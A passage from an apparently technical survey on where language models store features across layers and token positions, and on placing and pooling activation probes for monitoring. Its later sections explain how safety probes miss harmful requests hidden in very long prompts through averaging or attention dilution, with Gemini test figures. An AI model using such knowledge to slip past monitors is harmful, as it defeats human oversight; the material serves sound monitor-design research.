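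Qiao and colleagues tested where distant facts become readable. They trained seven small 18-layer models, one with full attention throughout and six that alternate global layers with windowed or recurrent ones. Each 16,000-token prompt contained one of eight "magic numbers" and ended with a request for it. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the number from the final token's vector. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent for four of the models. Layers are numbered from 0, and the odd-numbered layers are global in the last three models.

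| Model | Layer 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 16.5 | 47.7 | 95.3 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 89.6 | 74.9 |
| 128-token windows | 33.1 | 76.6 | 61.5 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 67.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent) | 13.8 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 61.7 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 35.8 |

In the mixed models, probe accuracy rises almost only at global layers and usually drops at the next layer. The number may still be present after the drop, because the residual stream carries it forward. But the next layer adds other information to the same vector, which can make the number harder for a linear probe to separate.

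Restricting the layers after training gave a similar result. When Qiao and colleagues limited the global layers to about 2,048 tokens, predictions that depend on distant text became much worse. Limiting the windowed or recurrent layers in the same way made little difference. The recurrent states in these models therefore contributed little long-range information, although their design allows them to carry it.

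These models have only about 0.2 billion parameters, and the probes covered one artificial task at the final token. Enouen and Galhotra provide some support from larger models. They copied activations from one prompt's run into another's to find the layer where each model retrieves an answer from its context. That layer was global in every model they selected that mixes windowed and global layers with different position encodings, including Gemma 4 31B. The output of a global layer in the middle of the network is therefore a good first choice for a probe at the end of a prompt.

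Wider windows didn't make the number easier to read. The best probe reached 87.3% with 512-token windows and 72.8% with 2,048-token ones. Qiao and colleagues argue that a wide window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the global layers learn long-range retrieval more slowly. With more training, the models came to perform similarly on long texts.

*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model whose first layer is global, so the input to every windowed layer can already contain information from the whole text. Replacing three quarters of the global layers with windowed ones still made the model worse. Giving the windowed layers more key-value heads and larger heads largely fixed this, which suggests that the problem was their capacity rather than their window size.

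### Position encodings and the Boxes task

Some models that mix windowed and global attention layers apply rotary position encodings only in the windowed layers. Enouen and Galhotra tested how this affects information about token order. They used three models that Qiao and colleagues had trained with the same settings, each with 30 layers and 665 million parameters. One has full attention and rotary encodings in every layer. The other two alternate global layers with layers that use 128-token windows, and only one of these two has rotary encodings in its global layers.

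Each prompt came from a task called Boxes and listed 20 statements such as "the hat is in Box C". Enouen and Galhotra trained two linear probes on the residual stream at the box letter's token, just before layer 15. One probe predicted the statement's place in the list (5% by chance), and the other predicted the object (about 1.2% by chance). They trained each probe on 1,000 prompts, tested it on another 1,000, and repeated this eight times with new prompts.

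| Model | Place in the list | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, rotary in every layer | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Windows, rotary in every layer | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Windows, rotary only in windowed layers | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Further training on 32,000-token texts changed these figures by at most 1.2 points.

The missing edges can't explain most of the loss. The second and third models have the same attention graph, yet the third loses four times as much accuracy on order. The list is only about 140 tokens long, well within the combined reach of the windowed layers before the probe. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that order is hard to learn when the layers with position encodings cover only nearby text and the layers that cover the whole text have no position encodings. If they are right, smaller windows should make order harder to read, but they have not yet tested this.

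To test which information the models use, they also copied the final token's vector between pairs of prompts designed so that retrieving by place and retrieving by object would give different answers. In the full-attention model, 17.6% of answers followed the place and 56.6% the object. The third model, in which place was harder to read, also relied on place less, with 10.0% of answers following the place and 68.6% the object.

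This change helps with some retrieval tasks and hurts with others. When a text contained several values under one key, the third model retrieved 80.8% of them, compared with 35.0% for the full-attention model. But when it had to pick one of four keys that shared two of their four words, it was right only 57.4% of the time, while the full-attention model was right 84.6% of the time.

Among 22 larger models, all those that varied their position encodings between layers relied less on position, relative to content, than any of those that used the same encoding in every layer. But the gap between the two groups was small, and the models differ in many other ways.

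### Selected and merged entries

The indexer in DeepSeek-V3.2 gives an earlier token s this score at position t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The edges depend on the prompt because the scores do. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine where a distant feature can appear.

Selection makes the derivative an even less reliable measure of influence. A slight change to an unselected token has no effect through that layer's global attention, but a larger change may cause the indexer to select the token.

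In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each position attends to 512 entries per selection, and groups of four or six layers share a selection. The lower half of the network makes three selections from entries that cover two tokens each, and the upper half makes five from entries that cover one token each. Not counting the windows, a position can therefore attend directly to at most 5,632 tokens across the whole network. That is about 0.6% of a million-token text, the longest the model supports.

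The upper 20 layers also take all their global keys and values from the residual stream at layer 20. If these layers compute something new at an early position, later positions can get it only through the 128-token windows. Any information a distant position can retrieve must therefore be in the stream by layer 20, so that layer is a natural place to probe for it.

Probing higher layers is also limited in practice, because the deployed system runs the upper 20 layers only on the last 128 tokens of a prompt. A monitor at layer 30 would therefore have no activations to read in the middle of a long document.

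Merging causes a different problem by mixing each token's information with that of its neighbors. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 41 global layers in the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of these, 21 select 512 entries and 20 read a cache that merges every 128 tokens into one entry. In those 20 layers, a phone number shares its entry with a paragraph of other text. The layers can retrieve only the mixture, even if a probe can easily read the number at its original position. The second version of Kwai's design, described in *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), reduces this problem by using the summaries to choose blocks of the original text, which the model can then attend to directly.

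All of this follows from the architectures, and it still needs testing with probes.

### Tokens trained to carry a text

Some systems go further and discard the text itself. They add a few extra tokens, often called gist tokens, after the text and train a model to gather the text's content in them. A second model then answers questions using only the gist tokens' final vectors. This bottleneck is deliberate, and the second model can't use any information from the text that those vectors lack.

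*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that models still answer much worse from compressed vectors than from the full text. The paper compared several compression methods by how well a model could reconstruct the original text from the vectors. Methods with worse reconstruction also gave worse answers, which suggests that compression loses information the answers need.

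In one widely used method, the gist tokens attended to much the same parts of the text and covered other parts poorly. The softmax normalises each token's attention separately, so nothing in the formula makes the gist tokens divide the text between them. Ye and colleagues also trained small compressors on the activations of one layer at a time. The compressors trained on the final layer, from which most of these systems take their gist vectors, gave the worst answers.

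The paper's own method combines activations from all layers and assigns shares of the text to the compressed vectors. It improved average F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, by up to 18.5%. This supports the paper's diagnosis, although the method changes several things at once.

Virtual nodes in graph neural networks pose a similar problem. These extra nodes connect to all the others, which shortens the paths between them, and act as a shared memory. In *Escaping Oversquashing*, Marcoccia (2026) proved a minimum size for this memory. The minimum is small, like the one Mishayev and colleagues proved for a central node, but each target must also be able to select its own entry. On Alon and Yahav's tree puzzle, memories with separately selectable rows succeeded up to depth 5. At that depth, pooled memories of similar or larger size got about 10.6% right.

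Later tokens can select among gist tokens in this way, but this helps little if the gist tokens all contain the same content. Marcoccia notes that when every row of the memory collects the same mixture, the memory works as if it had only one row.

Ye and colleagues measured reconstruction scores and answers, which show only how much is missing overall. Running the same probes on the original text and on the gist tokens would help identify which features the compression loses.

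## Which tokens carry which features in trained models

Training seems to give some ordinary tokens a function similar to that of gist tokens, which most language models don't have. Researchers have found representations of a review's sentiment at commas, a statement's truth at its full stop, and a planned rhyme at a line break. Such tokens are summary positions, where a model gathers information about the text before them.

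The evidence comes from several methods that support different claims. Probes test whether a feature can be read from the activations at a position. Activation patching and ablation test whether the model uses the feature there. Patching replaces the activations at that position with activations from a run on another prompt, and ablation removes them or one direction in them. Steering adds a vector chosen by the researcher, so it shows that the output responds to such a vector, but not that the model would have produced one there itself.

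### Words and their forms

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, reading each word at its last token. Some probes identified the word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and others its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes for the base form started at 80% to 100% accuracy and became less accurate in deeper layers. In Turkish, their accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. The accuracy of probes for English inflection stayed near 90% to 100% in every layer.

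In a control task that gave each word form a random label, the probes learned these labels almost as well as the real base forms. The high accuracy in early layers shows that a probe can tell words apart, as expected at the word's own position, but not that "walk" and "walked" share a representation. For inflection, the probes scored 40 to 60 points higher on the real labels than on the random ones, so they found a property that different words share.

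Both results show only that the features can be read. Li and Subramani also steered activations from one inflection to another, but they judged success by their probe's output rather than by the model's next word.

The residual stream explains most of this without graph theory, because it carries a word's embedding forward at the same position. In the middle layers, probes for a word's base form reached about 60% to 90% on the residual stream but only 20% to 40% on the output of attention heads.

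The decline with depth may occur because later layers have to predict the next word and the models have learned to keep less about the current one. There are two reasons to doubt that over-smoothing is the cause. Inflection is in the same vectors and hardly fades, although it is also an easier target because it has far fewer classes. And in OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, accuracy for base forms peaked early in training and then tended to fall, while the mask and the number of layers stayed the same.

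### Facts about a named entity

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model has to retrieve a fact that isn't in the prompt. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for where this happens by corrupting the name and then restoring one activation at a time. Restoring a middle-layer activation at the last token of the name made the right answer substantially more likely.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced the fact from the name to the end of the prompt. The vectors at the name gain information about the entity as they pass through the layers. When the researchers replaced these vectors in GPT-2 with versions from earlier layers, attention at the last position extracted the right attribute up to 50% less often. This is evidence that the model uses the information those layers add at the name. The right attribute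 ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average in the name's vector, but first in the output of attention. Attention therefore seemed to select the fact needed to complete the prompt.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) showed that this last conclusion was too simple. It found heads that attend to the last token of the name and extract the same attributes regardless of the question. For Michael Jordan, such a head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The model adds up the outputs of several mechanisms to get its answer, and some of those outputs don't depend on the question. A probe at the last position might therefore find "basketball" in a prompt about countries.

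These facts don't appear at "Michael" because the causal mask hides later tokens, so the model can't yet tell which Michael the text is about. The mask doesn't explain why they appear at "Jordan" rather than a few tokens later. The training objective might, since the words after a name often depend on whose name it is. Counting routes would favor earlier tokens, because the first token of a name has more routes to the end of the prompt than the last.

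### Clauses and sentences

The sentiment of a clause depends on several words, so no single token has to contain it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether a model gathers it at commas when classifying film reviews. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy by 38 points, to 62%, and shrank the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers by 71%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points and shrank the gap by 18%.

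The paper attributes nearly half of the accuracy that depends on this direction to the commas. Measured by the gap in scores, the share is only a quarter. Either share is large for tokens that have no sentiment of their own. Because the method was ablation, the result is evidence that the information at the commas is used by the model as well as readable there.

Models seem to store information about a statement's truth in a similar place. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) patched activations between prompts with a true statement, such as one placing Toronto in Canada, and a false one, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Patching affected whether the model called the statement true at three groups of positions: the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the end of the prompt. The paper hypothesizes that the statement's last word and full stop store whether it is true.

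Patching shows that the model uses these positions, but not which information it uses there, because patching copies the whole vector. The full stop might pass on which city the statement was about rather than a verdict, and later layers might then compute whether the statement is true. The prompts also began with two labelled examples, so by the third statement the model could predict that a truth judgement would follow. The results on question order suggest that a model might not compute the verdict at the full stop if the request for one came only after the statement.

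Two papers from 2026 tested how much of a sentence can be recovered from the vector at its full stop. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues trained small transformers to rebuild the preceding text from that vector alone, using vectors from seven models, including GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3 27B. They counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was right. Accuracy was perfect at all five depths they tested for sentences like "The spy helped the poet". It was typically above 85% for lists of three to five unrelated nouns and above 50% for more complicated sentences.

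The score was perfect at the first layer, where the full stop has attended to the other words only once, so its vector there is more likely to be a record of the words and their order than a summary of their meaning. McCoy and colleagues also found that word order described these vectors better than grammatical roles did. They note that rebuilding a sentence doesn't show that the language model itself uses the information.

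Zhang and McCoy (2026) give a reason for that caution in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. Their linear probes identified the subject, verb and object of a sentence from its full stop with high accuracy in three models. They then gave the models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and patched one position at a time. In early layers, the patch that changed the answer was at the subject's own token, and in late layers it was at the last token of the prompt. This suggests that the models fetched "linguist" from its original position and made little use of the copy at the full stop.

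*LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to rebuild the preceding text from each token's vector in passages from Wikipedia. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, determiners such as "the", prepositions and punctuation gave the best results, and nouns and adjectives gave the worst. The paper suggests that models store context in the first group. But a noun's vector also has to represent the noun, which may make the context harder to decode. The decoder may also have had more examples of the first group to learn from, because those tokens are common.

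Models seem to vary in how much they depend on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the activations of selected tokens to zero while models answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, keeping only the full stops and question marks was enough to preserve performance, and zeroing only those tokens ruined it. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in three layers, but in no layer was it both sufficient and necessary. Zeroing whole vectors may damage a model in other ways, so the difference between the models is more informative than any one result.

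### Preferences at the end of a turn

In chat models, a special token marks the end of the user's message. A few more tokens, including one that names the assistant's role, come before the reply. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a model's preferences at these positions. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B thousands of pairs of tasks, let the models choose which to do, and calculated a score for each task from the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's score from the model's activations at these positions when the prompt contained only that task.

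The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. On tasks from a topic the probe hadn't trained on, it was 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. Probes on a separate text-embedding model did worse, so the topic and wording of a task don't fully explain the result.

On Gemma, the end-of-turn token, the role token and the last token before the reply gave correlations within 0.01 of each other. The average of the task's own tokens did visibly worse. A simple explanation is that the causal mask prevents most of those tokens from attending to the whole task.

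The evidence that Gemma uses these positions comes from patching. Gilg and colleagues ran a pair of tasks in the opposite order, copied the vector at the end-of-turn token into the original run, and checked whether the choice flipped. Patching all layers at once flipped it in 57% of cases. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35.

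Preferences remain readable at the end-of-turn token well past layer 35. A probe there would still score well, but changing what it reads would no longer change the choice. The attention mask can't explain why patches stopped working, because the model has 62 layers and later tokens could still attend to this position in many of them.

The patched vector seems to represent both which place in the list to choose and which task the model preferred. On a smaller set of prompts, patching flipped 84% of choices when the receiving prompt contained the same tasks and 31% when it contained two unrelated tasks.

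Results for the preference direction are less clear. On Gemma, adding it to one task's tokens at layer 23 and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task anywhere from about 1% to 99%, depending on the strength and sign. In a pilot on Qwen with ten pairs of tasks, steering of similar strength changed choices by at most 6 points and much stronger steering by at most 17, even though the probe was more accurate on Qwen. Removing the direction from every token in Gemma changed only 1% to 2% of choices, usually fewer than removing random directions did. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model can make the choice using many other directions.

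For Qwen, the evidence shows only that preferences can be read at the turn boundary. For Gemma, it shows that the model uses the end-of-turn token, but not that the model depends on the direction the probe found.

### Rhymes at the line break

A planned rhyme differs from the other features because it concerns text the model hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call a representation a plan only if it causes a particular word or concept to appear later and also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. Decoding a future word isn't enough to show planning, because if a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict the later numbers even though the task needs no plan.

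The best-known evidence for such a plan comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," as Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?*. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the second line began. Suppressing them and injecting a different word changed the ending only when done at the newline. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

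Open models mostly behave differently. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they took the average difference between the activations for lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in the other, and added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line steered the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

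*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) directly compared where a feature can be read with where the model uses it. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyming word the model would write about eight tokens after the newline. In the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 points in the 1B model to 38 points in the 27B model. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

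Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one token with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that took on the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models patched, only Gemma-3-27B used the newline this way. In its earlier layers, the rhyme depended on the last word. Around layer 30, that dependence dropped sharply, and the rhyme came to depend on the newline instead. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 accounted for most of the transfer. The patching tests used only five pairs of prompts, and the results varied widely between pairs, but steering with many more prompts gave the same pattern in the three largest models.

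In the other large models, the newline probably attends to the last word and copies information about its sound, so the rhyme can be read there. But to produce the rhyme, these models seem to retrieve the sound from the last word itself. Hanna and Ameisen traced such a process in Qwen-3. Features that mark the approaching end of the second line cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound.

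Jacopin looked for a plan at the newline in four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the newline in Gemma 2 2B made the injected word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't change to match it. For example, one line began with "Around" but still ended with "out", which fit the original rhyme.

That method relies on features from a trained dictionary, which might not include the right ones. Jacopin therefore replaced the newline's entire vector, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with one from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, and the test could detect a rate of 1.4%. The newline's vector did vary with the rhyme word, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925 between the two versions, but the model made no detectable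 use of the difference when choosing its rhyme.

Researchers disagree about whether small models also shape the middle of the line to suit the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then let the model complete the rest. Even models with 1 billion parameters returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen found that lines written under steering made the new rhyme no easier for the model to reach than the original lines did. But they kept the first line in the prompt, so the model could get the rhyme from there, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between.

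Hanna and Ameisen found short-range plans. After "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B has features for "accountant" active at "is", the last token, and these raise the probability that the next word is "an" relative to "a".

### How the locations compare with the theory

The table lists the strongest claim that these experiments support for each feature, and the explanation that fits its location best.

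| Feature | Position | Strongest claim | Best explanation of the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | last token of the word | readable | residual stream |
| Facts about an entity | last token of its name | used | causal mask and training objective |
| Sentiment of a clause | commas | used | many words to combine |
| Truth of a statement | its last word and full stop | position used, content uncertain | causal mask and words to combine |
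| Subject, verb and object | full stop | readable | causal mask and broad attention |
| Choice between two tasks | end-of-turn token | used in Gemma-3-27B | causal mask and words to combine |
| Rhyme in most open models | last word of the first line | used | one source, which attention can reach directly |
| Rhyme in Gemma-3-27B | newline in later layers | used | unexplained |

The causal mask explains more of these results than any other factor. Each feature appears at or soon after the first position that can access all the words the feature depends on. But the mask determines only the earliest position where a feature can appear. In "The spy helped the poet.", the word "poet" can already attend to every other word, although McCoy and colleagues describe the full stop as the first place where information about the whole sentence is available. The full stop adds only the information that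 the sentence has ended, and its vector has little content of its own.

The training objective may explain why models gather information at such a token. The next sentence often depends on the whole of the last one, so it helps to have that information ready. The objective may also explain why long-range plans are weak. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model in training always receives the correct previous words, even when it would not have written them itself, which reduces the benefit of planning ahead. They expect models that train on their own output to face more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on measures of planning, which fits this expectation, though it is unclear which part of the tuning was responsible.

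Route counting predicts these results poorly. If the rhyme comes eight tokens after the newline in Gemma-3-27B, the last word of the first line has about 67 times as many routes as the newline to the position that predicts the rhyme. The ratio is only about 9 in Qwen3-32B and 11 in Llama-3.1-70B, partly because their tokenizers merge the comma and newline into one token. Counting routes would favour the last word most strongly in Gemma, the only model that comes to rely on the newline. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives an upper limit on influence, but it shows that the limit is of little use for predicting learned attention.

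Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, give a broader reason not to expect early tokens to dominate. They compressed groups of activations into discrete codes and measured how much information the codes shared. Next-token predictions shared the most information with the last layers and the most recent positions, although earlier positions were still informative. How far ahead the activations carried information depended on the task. These statistical associations don't show that the model uses the information, but the method avoids the problem that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself.

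Over-smoothing could explain why the three turn-boundary tokens in Gemma gave nearly equal correlations, but the three tokens could also have attended independently to the same text. The rhyme experiments count against strong smoothing because they suggest that adjacent positions in the same model can have quite separate functions. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the comma between the last word and the newline had almost no effect on the rhyme, while patching either the word or the newline did affect it.

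Limited bandwidth fits better, but the more relevant limit is how many tokens a later position can usefully attend to at once. Vector size is not the constraint, since a list of five nouns from the 300 that McCoy and colleagues used takes only about 41 bits, and even the smallest vectors they tested have 1,600 numbers. Sentiment, truth and a choice between two tasks all require the model to combine several words, and there is evidence that models use a summary position for these features. The subject of a sentence and the sound of a rhyme each have a single source, and most models seem to fetch them directly. This pattern comes only from comparing different models and methods after the fact. A fair test would patch both kinds of feature in the same model.

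The theory did not predict that Gemma-3-27B would use the newline. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is larger and doesn't use the newline, while Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma 2 9B at that token. The theory also didn't predict that so few heads would move the rhyme, or that determiners would retain more context than nouns. The bounds depend on positions and attention weights, not on the kind of word at each position.

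Much of the causal evidence for boundary tokens also comes from Gemma-3-27B. The layers where its newline token takes over carrying the rhyme information are close to those where patching its end-of-turn token changes its choices. Both results may reflect a general tendency in that model to store information at boundary tokens. It is uncertain whether other large models share this tendency, since Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no sign of it for rhymes, and nobody has yet reported the end-of-turn patching test on either.

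## Placing a probe and combining its scores over many tokens

The experiments in the last section mapped a few features one position at a time, but a monitoring probe has to work on prompts that nobody has mapped. Its builder must choose a layer, the positions to read in that layer, and a pooling rule that combines their scores into one. If any of these is chosen badly, the probe can miss a feature that the model represents clearly.

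### Choosing a layer

The layer is usually the easiest choice, because a wide range of middle layers tends to work. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested probes at ten depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes detected whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive, and whether the model could reach a correct answer to a question. In every model, a layer 44% of the way through, which they had chosen in advance, came within 0.4 percentage points of the best layer's average AUC.

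*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) also compared locations within each layer, such as the attention output and the inside of the MLP. The study ran more than 144,000 probing tests on vision and language models. In language models, a good fixed choice was the normalised vector that enters the MLP at 60% depth. Compared with probing the final residual stream, it gave on average 86% of the improvement available from choosing the best location for each task. Reading after normalisation also avoids the huge norms that massive activations cause in the raw stream.

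Combining layers can help a little more. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on six models to predict whether a question requires an outside tool. The middle layer beat the last one in four of the six models, by at most 0.023 AUROC. A probe on all layers beat the better of these two single-layer probes by 0.024 to 0.033, but in Llama 3.3 70B its input was 81 times as large as theirs.

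These averages can hide differences between models. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looked for signs that an agent had read instructions planted in its data. Some models had a broad range of good layers and others a narrow one. The paper suggests choosing the layer on a small labelled set and fixing it before any further testing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used cross-validation on its training data to choose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. In models that mix windowed and global attention, it makes sense to include global layers near the middle as candidates, since the "magic number" probes did best there.

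### One position or many

The simplest probe reads one position p:

score = w·xₚ + b

p is usually the last token of the text or one of the turn-boundary tokens after it, because everything in the text is reachable there. This works well when the text has a single overall verdict. Sadeghi and Becker found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the last token's score separated the two classes better than the highest score over all tokens in all three models. Their texts were Yelp reviews and answers to short questions.

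Probing a single position works less well when the evidence is spread across many tokens. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, and tested them on six datasets unlike the training data. Probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly. The best probes combined the scores of all the tokens. McKenzie and colleagues say this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

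*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found the same for hallucinations in answers of about 740 tokens. On both Llama models tested, four detectors that combined many positions beat three that read a fixed position. The paper counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of the checked names and other entities in it lacked support. Answer length predicted hallucination only weakly, so it does not explain the result.

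We would expect this from limited bandwidth, since the model gains little by carrying a trace of one false date to the end of a long answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) similarly argues that each activation contains earlier context, but in compressed and filtered form, so pooling can recover information that no single position has kept.

### Pooling rules

The score at position j in a text of n tokens is sⱼ = w·xⱼ. We can add the constant b after pooling. The last column shows how much the pooled score changes when one token's score rises slightly.

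| Rule | Pooled score | Effect of one token |
|---|---|---|
| Single position | sₚ | 1 at p, 0 elsewhere |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 1/n |
| Maximum of a moving average | maxₜ mₜ, where mₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 | at most α |
| Attention | Σⱼ aⱼ(v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₜ exp(q·xₜ) | aⱼ |
| Maximum | maxⱼ sⱼ | 1 at the highest token, 0 elsewhere |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest mean over any T tokens in a row | 1/T in the best window, 0 elsewhere |

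An attention probe learns a vector q that determines each token's weight and a vector v that determines the score the token contributes. Unlike a query inside the model, q is the same for every text. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a softmax probe, which weights each token by exp(sⱼ/φ), where sⱼ is the token's own score. A large φ makes this rule behave like the mean and a small φ like the maximum.

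All of these rules can run while the model reads or writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an attention probe can update its score one token at a time, so its total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

Special tokens should be excluded from pooling, as they were in Odonnat and colleagues' tests. An attention sink with an extreme norm might have the highest score in every prompt, and the maximum would then depend only on that token.

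Taking the mean over tokens can also make a probe's score depend on the length of the text. Some probes use the difference in activations between two versions of a claim, such as one ending in "true" and one ending in "false". Because of the causal mask, the two versions have identical activations until the token where they diverge. If that is the last token, the mean difference is the last token's difference divided by the number of tokens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports this problem with probes trained on some datasets and applied to others. Prompts in one dataset had a median length of 17 to 20 tokens, and in another about 195, so the division shrank the same difference about ten times as much in the second. Removing the division lowered the share of short claims that one probe classified as true from 66% to 55%.

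### How pooling loses a clear signal

Averaging a probe's scores over n tokens gives each token an influence of 1/n, much as uniform attention does in a single layer. Pooling therefore adds another bottleneck after the model's computation, and a feature can be readable at the tokens where it occurs but undetectable in the final score.

Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens. Fifty of them belong to a harmful request and score +10, the rest score −1, and the probe raises an alarm above zero. The mean is

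(50 × 10 − 899,950) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999

A prompt with no harmful request would score −1, so the request changed the score by only 0.0006. The same 50 tokens would have triggered the alarm in any prompt shorter than 550 tokens.

An attention probe can avoid this only if it gives the relevant tokens much larger weights. For 50 relevant tokens to get half the total weight in a 900,000-token prompt, their logits (the values q·xⱼ) must exceed the others by ln(899,950/50), or about 9.8. In a 5,000-token prompt, a lead of 4.6 is enough, but a probe that learned that lead would put only 0.5% of its attention on the 50 tokens in the 900,000-token prompt. The model's own softmax attention is subject to the same dispersion.

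The next table gives the pooled score for two arrangements of the 50 tokens, with α = 0.5, windows of 10 tokens and an attention lead of 4.6.

| Rule | All 50 in a row | All 50 far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.999 | −0.999 |
| Attention | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Maximum of a moving average | 10 | 4.5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 10 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

The plain maximum looks best here only because no irrelevant token ever scores high. Suppose instead that one irrelevant token in a million does. If these high scores occur independently, the maximum raises a false alarm on 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts. Neighbouring scores are correlated in practice, which lowers the second figure, but the risk still grows with length. A rolling mean reduces this risk because several tokens in a row have to score high.

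Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analysed the same effect inside the model, where the highest-scoring distractor competes with the relevant text for attention. In their simplified model, the relevant text's lead must grow at least as fast as √(log N) for N distractors. This factor grows slowly, rising by about 40% between 1,000 and 900,000 distractors. However, training a probe on short prompts does nothing to make it learn the larger margin.

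### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these rules on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes to detect prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on one layer halfway through the model, using 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short single messages. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a separate set of short prompts. They used the same set to choose that probe's alarm threshold.

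They then tested the probes on prompts near Gemini's length limit. The benign prompts combined ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the attack prompts similarly, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
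| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, tested with maxima | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention, the selected design | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

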